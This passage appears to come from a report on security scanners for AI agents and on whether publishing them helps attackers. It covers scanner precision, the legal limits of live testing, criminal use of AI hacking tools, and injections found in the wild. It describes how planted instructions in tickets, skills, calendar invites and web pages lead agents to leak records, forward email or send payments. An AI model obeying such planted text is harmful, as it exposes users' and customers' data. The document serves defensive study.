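The scanner is the same in every row. Its maker could test it on equal numbers of good and bad skills and truthfully report that 96% of its alarms were right, but in a registry that installed it, about 26 in every 27 alarms would be wrong. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.16% for even half the alarms in these registries to be right.

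*MalSkills* (2026) shows that a low false-alarm rate is possible. It scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries and flagged 620. The researchers reviewed all 620 and confirmed 400 (about 65%) as malicious. The other 220 were false alarms, about 0.15% of the skills scanned. The platforms had not yet confirmed the findings when the paper reported them. As with the popular skills that Mecca and colleagues scanned, nobody reviewed the skills that passed, so recall is unknown, and a scanner can keep false alarms low by flagging only the most obvious attacks.

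Liu and colleagues improved the precision of their search by running the suspicious skills. Of the 762 that misbehaved, 157 (21%) were malicious. But each run lasted at most 60 seconds. The team later reviewed 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills that it had not confirmed, and judged that 93% contained triggers that the test had not set off, such as running on a company's live server. Another 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session.

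That review means the 3.7% can't be taken at face value. If every skill with an unused trigger were malicious, there would be about 3,850 more malicious skills, and over nine in ten of the original alarms would have been right. But that is hard to reconcile with the team's account of the 605 skills that misbehaved but were not confirmed as malicious in the final review. The team describes most of them as harmless tools, such as password managers. The arithmetic of rare targets holds either way, but the true share of malicious skills in these registries remains uncertain, and the 157 is a lower bound on their number.

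The registries eventually removed all 157. This adds some support for the researchers' findings, because a registry can see download records and an author's history, but the decisions were not fully independent, since the researchers had supplied the evidence with each report.

Counts of confirmed malicious skills also overstate the variety of attacks. One publisher had produced 85 of the 157, using a template that imitated a different brand each time. Of the malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from ClawHub, 86% relied on the fake helper programs described earlier. The security firm Snyk also scanned ClawHub and confirmed 76 malicious skills, as reported in Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2026). That total counts republished copies separately, and the team did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. A scanner could do well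 on any of these collections by recognising one or two campaigns and still miss an attack written for a particular shop.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports 131 confirmed malicious skills, 82 of which hid their purpose behind a harmless cover story. In the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, 84% of the flaws were in SKILL.md and under 9% were in scripts, so a registry that scans only code would miss most of them.

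### The constraints on live testing

The shop's developers are allowed to attack their own support agent, but the agent sends text to a rented model, stores tickets with a software supplier and sends email through another company. The shop can only permit tests of systems it controls, so before a live test the developers need to read each supplier's rules on security testing and ask the supplier about anything unclear.

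#### Authorisation and the law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 creates a similar offence. It is less clear how such laws apply to someone who types a persuasive message into a public chat window, since that involves no stolen password. The legal risk grows if the message makes the agent open private records or run commands on the company's server.

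Testers acting in good faith have only partial legal protection. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research, but that policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing. The UK act, as Parliament passed it, has no equivalent defence. A service's terms may also forbid attack attempts, automated use or copying of its output, and the company can enforce them by closing the tester's account or suing for breach of contract.

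Some companies offer a research safe harbour, a written promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow their testing rules. A company can make this promise only for itself, and the promise usually covers only the products and methods it lists. If the support agent's email tool reached another company during a test, the shop's safe harbour would not protect the tester from legal action by that company.

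The four product tests handled permission differently. Perplexity hired its auditors, so they could attack an unreleased browser under a contract. The AgentFuzz and VIPER-MCP teams ran open-source software on their own machines, which avoids most questions of access but may not reproduce the filters and permissions of a commercial service. The HouYi team tested live products from unaffiliated vendors. It limited repeated attempts so as not to waste the vendors' resources, and it named only the three products whose makers agreed.

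#### Other people's data

A successful leakage test on a live service can expose a real person's information to the tester. Deleting the data at once does not undo that harm, and privacy law may require the company to report the exposure. The safer method is to open two test accounts, put a canary in one, and try to retrieve it from the other. This can prove that the barrier between customers has failed without exposing any real customer's data. If another customer's data appears anyway, the tester should stop, since further copies add little to the proof.

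Scans of public files raise similar problems. Holzbauer and colleagues found 12 working passwords and access keys in published skills. Confirming that a key works requires trying it, and even a harmless trial uses another person's account. They also found 121 skills that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub projects, whose names an attacker could have claimed. They checked this by registering the old account names without creating the projects, so existing links kept working. They kept the names so that nobody else could take them.

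False accusations can also do harm, so Liu and colleagues used anonymous labels for the skills they confirmed. They left doubtful cases to the registries' maintainers, because a legitimate security-testing tool may contain much the same code as an attack.

#### Effects on third parties

Testing an agent can have effects outside the test environment. For example, if a planted instruction tells a support agent to email a customer record, and the test copy still has the live email tool, a real person may receive the message. An attacking model that generates new attacks during the test adds to the risk, because its developers cannot list them all in advance.

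Testing a skill can also affect people outside the test. One skill that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious told the agent to secretly copy every email to an attacker. Running it with a live email account would have sent the attacker private messages meant for those people.

The strongest precaution is a network rule that lets the test system contact only addresses the developers have approved. A written instruction to stay within bounds is weaker because the model may not follow it. The shop should also replace its email and payment tools with imitations, limit the number of actions, and give one person a way to stop the run. Someone should read the network log the same day to catch any message that got out.

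These precautions reduce what a scan can find. Liu and colleagues gave each suspicious skill fake passwords and recorded its network traffic without letting it reach the outside. This protected other people from live malware, but a skill that first has to download its harmful part would have had nothing to run. Similarly, testing the shop's agent with an imitation email tool keeps customers safe but will not show whether the real mail server would have blocked the message. The developers can test that step separately by sending an invented record from the real server to an outside address they own.

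## Whether publishing scanners helps attackers

Criminals can download garak, PyRIT or Promptfoo as easily as developers can, and the licences do not limit users to testing their own systems. In 2026, David Shipley of Beauceron Security objected to the publication of CyberStrikeAI, an open-source program that uses AI to run more than 100 hacking tools. In remarks carried by longform.social, he called it "irresponsible" to publish something so sophisticated and so capable of harm. 0DIN defends publishing its own scanner, arguing that defenders need shared tools because attacks develop faster than any single team can follow.

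### What a release can give away

A scanner release can include the engine that sends attacks and records the replies, the attack texts, a list of targets that failed, and the knowledge that a particular flaw exists. These help attackers and defenders to very different degrees.

A scanner's engine is more useful to defenders than to attackers, because defenders need to try many attacks through every route, count the results and repeat the whole scan after each change. An attacker needs only one attack that works, and can tell that it worked when the stolen data arrives. A short script and a rented model are often enough. An engine that invents and improves attacks, such as garak's agent_breaker, is a partial exception, because it supplies some of the skill that an inexperienced attacker lacks.

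Anyone can paste an attack text into a support ticket without understanding it. Its usefulness to an attacker depends on its age and on which models it has broken. Gray Swan's competition showed that attacks that beat a strong model often work on weaker ones too. A new text that beats a strong model would therefore be useful against many companies at once. But most probes in free scanners are older attacks that model makers can also download and train against.

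A list of vulnerable targets helps attackers the most, since each defender needs only the entry for their own system. A skill catalogue that shows scanner verdicts beside each skill helps people avoid installing bad ones, but an attacker could use the same page to find popular skills that handle outside text carelessly, then plant instructions where those skills will read them.

Little about injection in general is still secret, because Greshake and colleagues described indirect injection in 2023. Knowledge of a flaw in a specific product is more sensitive. Someone who hears that a browser assistant will open its user's email while summarising a web page knows what to try, even if the finder withholds the wording of the attack.

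### The argument for harm

The argument that publishing a scanner increases harm overall depends on three premises: that attackers lack such a tool, that they would use it once they had it, and that they would gain more from it than defenders do.

#### Do attackers lack the tool?

Some criminals are already building their own attack tools. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for programs that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. The calendar version targets assistants that summarise a person's schedule, and in Proofpoint's example the invitation was added to the calendar without the owner accepting it. People are paying for programs that overlap with free software, or sellers at least expect them to, perhaps because buyers want a ready-made way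 to deliver attacks more than they want a test harness.

This reply is less convincing for unskilled attackers. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a person or small group who broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker used commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write the scripts, but could not debug a failed attack or adapt when a network differed from the plan. A well-maintained public tool that adapts its attacks could make up for these weaknesses.

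#### Would they use it?

Proofpoint suspects that tricking people still works so well that most criminals have not turned to attacking AI systems. If that is right, even a good free injection tool has few hostile users for now. The incentive to attack agents will grow as they gain access to money. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

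#### Who gains more?

Suppose that total harm is the number of attacks, times the share that succeed, times the average damage. Publication multiplies the number of attacks by 1 + x, and the repairs it prompts multiply the success rate by 1 − y. If the average damage stays the same, harm falls only if

(1 + x)(1 − y) < 1

If publishing a scanner leads to 20% more attacks, repairs have to cut the success rate by more than a sixth for the number of successful attacks to fall. That is hard when few owners scan. Suppose attackers spread their attempts evenly across agents, 10% of owners use the scanner, and each of them halves the success rate against their own agent. The overall success rate then falls by 5%, which offsets a rise in attacks of only about 5.3%.

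These numbers are invented, but the harm would be distributed similarly with others. Owners who scan get all the benefit of the repairs, while those who don't scan face more attacks with the same defences. Attackers may also move from the first group to the second. According to AWS, the firewall attacker gave up on well-defended networks and looked for easier ones. A public scanner could therefore help the shop a good deal and leave a neighbouring business worse off.

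The third premise depends on how many owners scan and repair their agents, which no study of injection scanners has settled. The closest evidence comes from older security tools.

### SATAN, Metasploit and published exploit code

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that checked the machines on a network for known weaknesses and explained how to fix them. Critics predicted a wave of break-ins by people who could never have found the weaknesses themselves. Farmer left a job at Silicon Graphics in a dispute over the project. CERT, a US centre that coordinated responses to attacks, issued an advisory shortly before the release. Other groups soon distributed free programs that detected SATAN scans.

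The predicted wave of attacks did not occur, although attack records at the time were too poor to reveal a modest increase. The free scanner also did not lead everyone to repair their systems. In December 1996, Farmer surveyed about 1,700 prominent sites, including banks and newspapers, and found serious weaknesses at roughly 60% of them.

SATAN reported weaknesses without exploiting them. Metasploit, which HD Moore released in 2003, packaged working exploits so that a user could break into a machine without knowing how the exploit worked. Critics objected that this helped novices attack systems. Supporters answered that a working exploit can convince a reluctant vendor that a flaw is real and can test whether a repair holds. Both sides had a point, since Metasploit became a standard tool for penetration testers, and AWS found that the firewall attacker's documents included plans to use Meterpreter,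 a Metasploit component.

Dynamic scanners for agents resemble Metasploit more than SATAN in this respect. A network scanner can often recognise a vulnerable program from its version number, but no version number shows whether an agent will obey a planted instruction. A dynamic scanner therefore has to send an attack, and any attack that succeeds is also a working exploit. Static scanners avoid this problem because they can report a weakness without a working attack.

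*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared ordinary software flaws that finders disclosed in full with flaws they disclosed through more limited channels. After full disclosure, attacks began sooner and reached more of the potential targets, but the total volume of attacks did not change.

Disclosure also speeds up repairs. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that it made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Even when a flaw is kept secret, its patch can reveal it. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, found that attacks rose sharply when a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, then declined.

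For ordinary software, publication leads to both earlier attacks and earlier patches. This tradeoff can be worthwhile if the patches work and people install them.

### Criminal use of open hacking tools driven by AI

The best-documented recent cases involve tools that use AI to attack ordinary computer networks. None of these tools scans AI agents, but the cases show how quickly criminals take an interest in free software and how hard it is to tell what they gained from it.

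HexStrike-AI is an open-source framework for security testers that lets a language model run more than 150 tools through MCP. On 26 August 2025, Citrix disclosed three flaws in NetScaler, equipment that many companies use to control access to their networks. Check Point found that within 12 hours people on criminal forums were discussing using HexStrike-AI to exploit the flaws. One claimed to have succeeded, and others offered lists of apparently vulnerable machines for sale.

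The forum posts support the premise that criminals would use a free tool, but they do not confirm any break-ins with it. The claim that HexStrike-AI cut days of work to under ten minutes came from the attackers, who had reason to boast. Attackers were already exploiting one of the three flaws, which suggests that skilled people did not need the tool. In a shorter summary, Check Point Research said only that criminals had tried to repurpose it.

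The evidence for CyberStrikeAI is firmer. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* attributes the program to a developer in China with some ties to the Chinese government. According to The Hacker News (2026), Team Cymru detected the use of CyberStrikeAI after analysing an internet address from which the firewall attacker had scanned for targets. AWS lists the same address as part of the attacker's infrastructure but does not name CyberStrikeAI.

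The attacker therefore probably had the tool, but may not have needed it. AWS found no exploitation of flaws in the firewalls. The attacker got in through weak passwords and management pages exposed to the internet, and had a large collection of AI-written scripts and several other open-source tools. Most of the attacker's attempts at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks failed.

SC Media's *Novel CyberStrikeAI tool exploited in attacks* reports that Team Cymru saw 21 addresses running the program between 20 January and 26 February 2026. The figure counts servers, some of which may have belonged to legitimate testers. It shows that defenders can sometimes spot a public tool from outside, as they could with SATAN. This advantage is limited because, as AWS warns, penetration testers and criminals use many of the same programs, so finding one on a network is weak evidence of an attack.

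AWS presents the campaign as part of a wider trend in which commercial AI services let unskilled attackers operate at scale. It attributes the attacker's advantage to efficiency and scale rather than greater technical skill, and still considers basic precautions, such as patching software promptly and managing passwords well, the most effective defence.

We would expect greater scale if packaged tools were helping attackers, so the case gives some support to the argument that publishing them does harm. However, it does not separate the effect of published tools from that of the commercial AI services. If basic precautions are the best defence, free scanners are also more useful, because they show owners which precautions they lack.

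### Hostile injections outside the laboratory

Criminals and state-aligned groups have started to use prompt injection, but there is little evidence so far that it works. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, a research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement whose page contained hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve the ad. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working ad checker. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reports that a hacking group put an injection in a malicious script to disrupt AI tools that examine code.

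Two large surveys looked for injections on public web pages. Both used Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of pages, and started by searching for well-known phrases.

Google used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, then had people check the results. Most of the injections were pranks or attempts to promote a website, influence AI readers or deter them. A few aimed to steal data or delete files, but these were crude. Google did not find significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet used that research on a large scale.

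This is the most direct evidence on whether attackers reuse published attack texts, and it counts against the argument that publishing does harm. But the archive leaves out most social media and everything behind a login, and it contains no emails or support tickets, which are the most likely routes into the shop's agent. The search would also have missed any published prompt that an attacker had rewritten without its familiar phrases. Google did see the malicious category grow by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

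*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive and added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. It checked 31,206 matches and confirmed 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. In the archive alone, only 285 of 24.8 million hosts had an injection, or about one in 87,000.

Only 13 of the 15,387 tried to steal data. Nine asked for a system prompt and four for other secrets. Their main targets were customer-support agents, which are attractive because they often have access to customer records.

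The injections also rarely worked, so attackers who copied them would have gained little. In 5,200 trials with 13 models that summarised web pages, the highest success rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, such as headings and tags, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

#### Why shared wording does not point to scanners

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the injections. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, written for the security firm Forcepoint, Sewani noticed similar repetition in a much smaller sample and took it as a sign of "organized tooling". People may have been copying the texts from open-source scanners.

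The search methods explain some of the repetition, because a search for stock phrases misses injections with original wording. Khodayari and colleagues looked for 3,963 phrases drawn from earlier research, articles and demonstrations, plus systematic variations on them. Sewani searched for only four phrases.

Four of the ten most common injection templates each appeared on a single host. One of them, an instruction to send the user to a different website, accounted for 1,262 injections. The site's owner had probably put the text in a page design that the software repeated across the site.

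About 78% of the injections were in material from the site's own operator, so most were not the work of intruders. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots. More than half of the injections were in the headers that a web server sends before a page, and over four in five of those used the same invented header name. That pattern would result if site owners copied a configuration from one another.

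Sewani's ten examples fit this explanation too. One is a request for a poem about corn, and another is an instruction to credit the site's author and keep repeating the word "cows". Even Unit 42's article on injection opens with a notice to AI agents about how to treat its contents.

One template, an instruction to repeat a fixed piece of text, appeared on 1,018 hosts, almost always once per host. It probably reached them from a common source, but that could just as easily have been a widely copied server setting, a software package or a blog post as a scanner. The stock phrases were in articles and papers long before most of these tools existed.

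A distinctive piece of text would be better evidence that attackers copy from scanners. Many probes try to make the agent output a marker phrase that means nothing outside the test. If such a phrase appeared nowhere before a scanner's release and then appeared on hostile pages, attackers would probably have copied it from the scanner.

### Why it matters whether anyone can fix the flaw

Publication is worthwhile for ordinary software because a patch can end the danger. The flaws that VIPER-MCP found in MCP servers can be patched. Once a developer makes the server check the file path before running a command, the published attack stops working against everyone who updates. Defenders benefit for as long as the software is in use, well beyond the few weeks in which attackers gain.

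Agents often remain vulnerable to injection after disclosure. Perplexity fixed the flaws that auditors found in its Comet browser, but other groups later broke it in different ways. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes indirect injection as a problem engineers must keep working on rather than solve once. Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless, because an attacker will search for the ones that get through. That may be too harsh for a shop whose staff would notice hundreds of strange tickets, but even that shop cannot fix the problem permanently with a patch.

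A vendor can train its model to refuse a published attack text, but an attacker can reword the text, and businesses that run older models will not get the training. Publishing a text that breaks several current models therefore gives attackers something they can use right away, while most agent owners have no immediate way to remove the weakness it exploits.

Owners can still limit the damage. If the shop learns that a document attached to a ticket can make its agent email a customer's record to a stranger, it can restrict the email tool to the customer who filed the ticket. That repair works against every wording of the attack. To make it, the developers need to know the route and the harmful action. They need a working attack text mainly to test the repair, and they can often generate one themselves.

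A general description of a flaw gives defenders most of what they need. Publishing the exact text of an attack also saves attackers most of the work. The case for eventually publishing everything is stronger when a patch can remove the bug.

### Release choices and their costs

| Choice | Cost to defenders | Cost to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | They may face earlier attacks on flaws they have not repaired | None |
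| Notice to vendors first | Owners wait, and cannot test for the flaw in the meantime | They lose their head start on the products concerned |
| Withheld or delayed probes | Free users can get a clean scan while a known attack would succeed | They have to find a working attack themselves or obtain restricted access |
| Proof of ownership before scanning | Some set-up work, and trouble with systems that a supplier runs | They cannot use the hosted service against strangers, though they can remove the check from open code |
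| Aggregate results only | Customers cannot tell which products to avoid, and outsiders cannot check the findings | They have to find the vulnerable targets themselves |

#### Notice to vendors

Security researchers commonly give a vendor a fixed period, often 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it. This suits a coding flaw with one responsible developer. An injection that breaks a shop's agent may involve the company that trained the model, the makers of the agent software and the shop itself. Each can reduce the risk, but perhaps none can remove the flaw. When the period ends, the finder may have to choose between publishing an attack that still works and keeping quiet indefinitely. One compromise is to publish on time how the injection reaches the agent and what harm it could do, but withhold the injected text.

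#### Withheld and delayed probes

Withholding working attacks from a free scanner leaves attackers with more work to do, but it also makes the scanner less effective. After Gray Swan's competition, for example, the organisers withheld every attack that had worked on closed commercial models, so a scan with the published attacks would reveal little about those models.

0DIN gives away its scanning engine but not all of its probes, and promises to release some of the rest to the open-source community from time to time. It also sells collections of probes in formats that work with PyRIT and garak. On its page about agents, 0DIN invites customers to run their agent against a public injection and against one of its own live exploits to see the difference.

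When a company advertises probes that are available only in its paid scanner, it is marketing the product but also fairly describing what users of the free version would miss. Keeping the probes secret makes them harder for attackers to misuse and easier to sell, so outsiders cannot tell which reason explains a long delay in releasing them. A published schedule, such as release six months after the vendors of the affected products are notified, would make the safety reason easier to believe. Checks on paying customers would also matter, because a criminal can buy a subscription.

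#### Proof of ownership

Hosted website scanners often ask customers to prove they control a site by placing a code on it. The maker of an agent scanner could ask the shop to do the same on its website or in the agent's settings. This check would do little in open-source software that runs entirely on the user's computer, because anyone could delete it from the code. It would be more effective for Promptfoo's remote plugins, because Promptfoo generates those attacks on servers it controls.

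The shop might struggle to pass a genuine ownership check, because other companies run its ticket system and its model. Such checks would stop casual misuse of a hosted service, but the shop would still need its suppliers' consent.

#### Aggregate results

Researchers can publish how many products failed without naming them, as the HouYi team did for most of its targets. This shows the industry that it has a problem without giving attackers a ready-made list of targets. However, customers may go on using a vulnerable product, and other researchers cannot repeat the test. Telling each vendor privately reduces the risk to customers, and naming the products once they are repaired reduces both problems.

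#### Matching the choice to the content

A maker can release different parts of a scanner on different terms. The engine and the older attack texts are good candidates for full release, because attackers have substitutes for them and defenders can inspect and improve them. A maker should tell the owners of vulnerable deployments before naming those deployments publicly. Attack texts that still break current models are the hardest case. Delaying their release until a fixed date, while giving early access to owners who can prove what they run, would preserve much of their value for testing without making them available to everyone immediately. Releasing a text too early is harder to correct than withholding it too long, because the maker cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.
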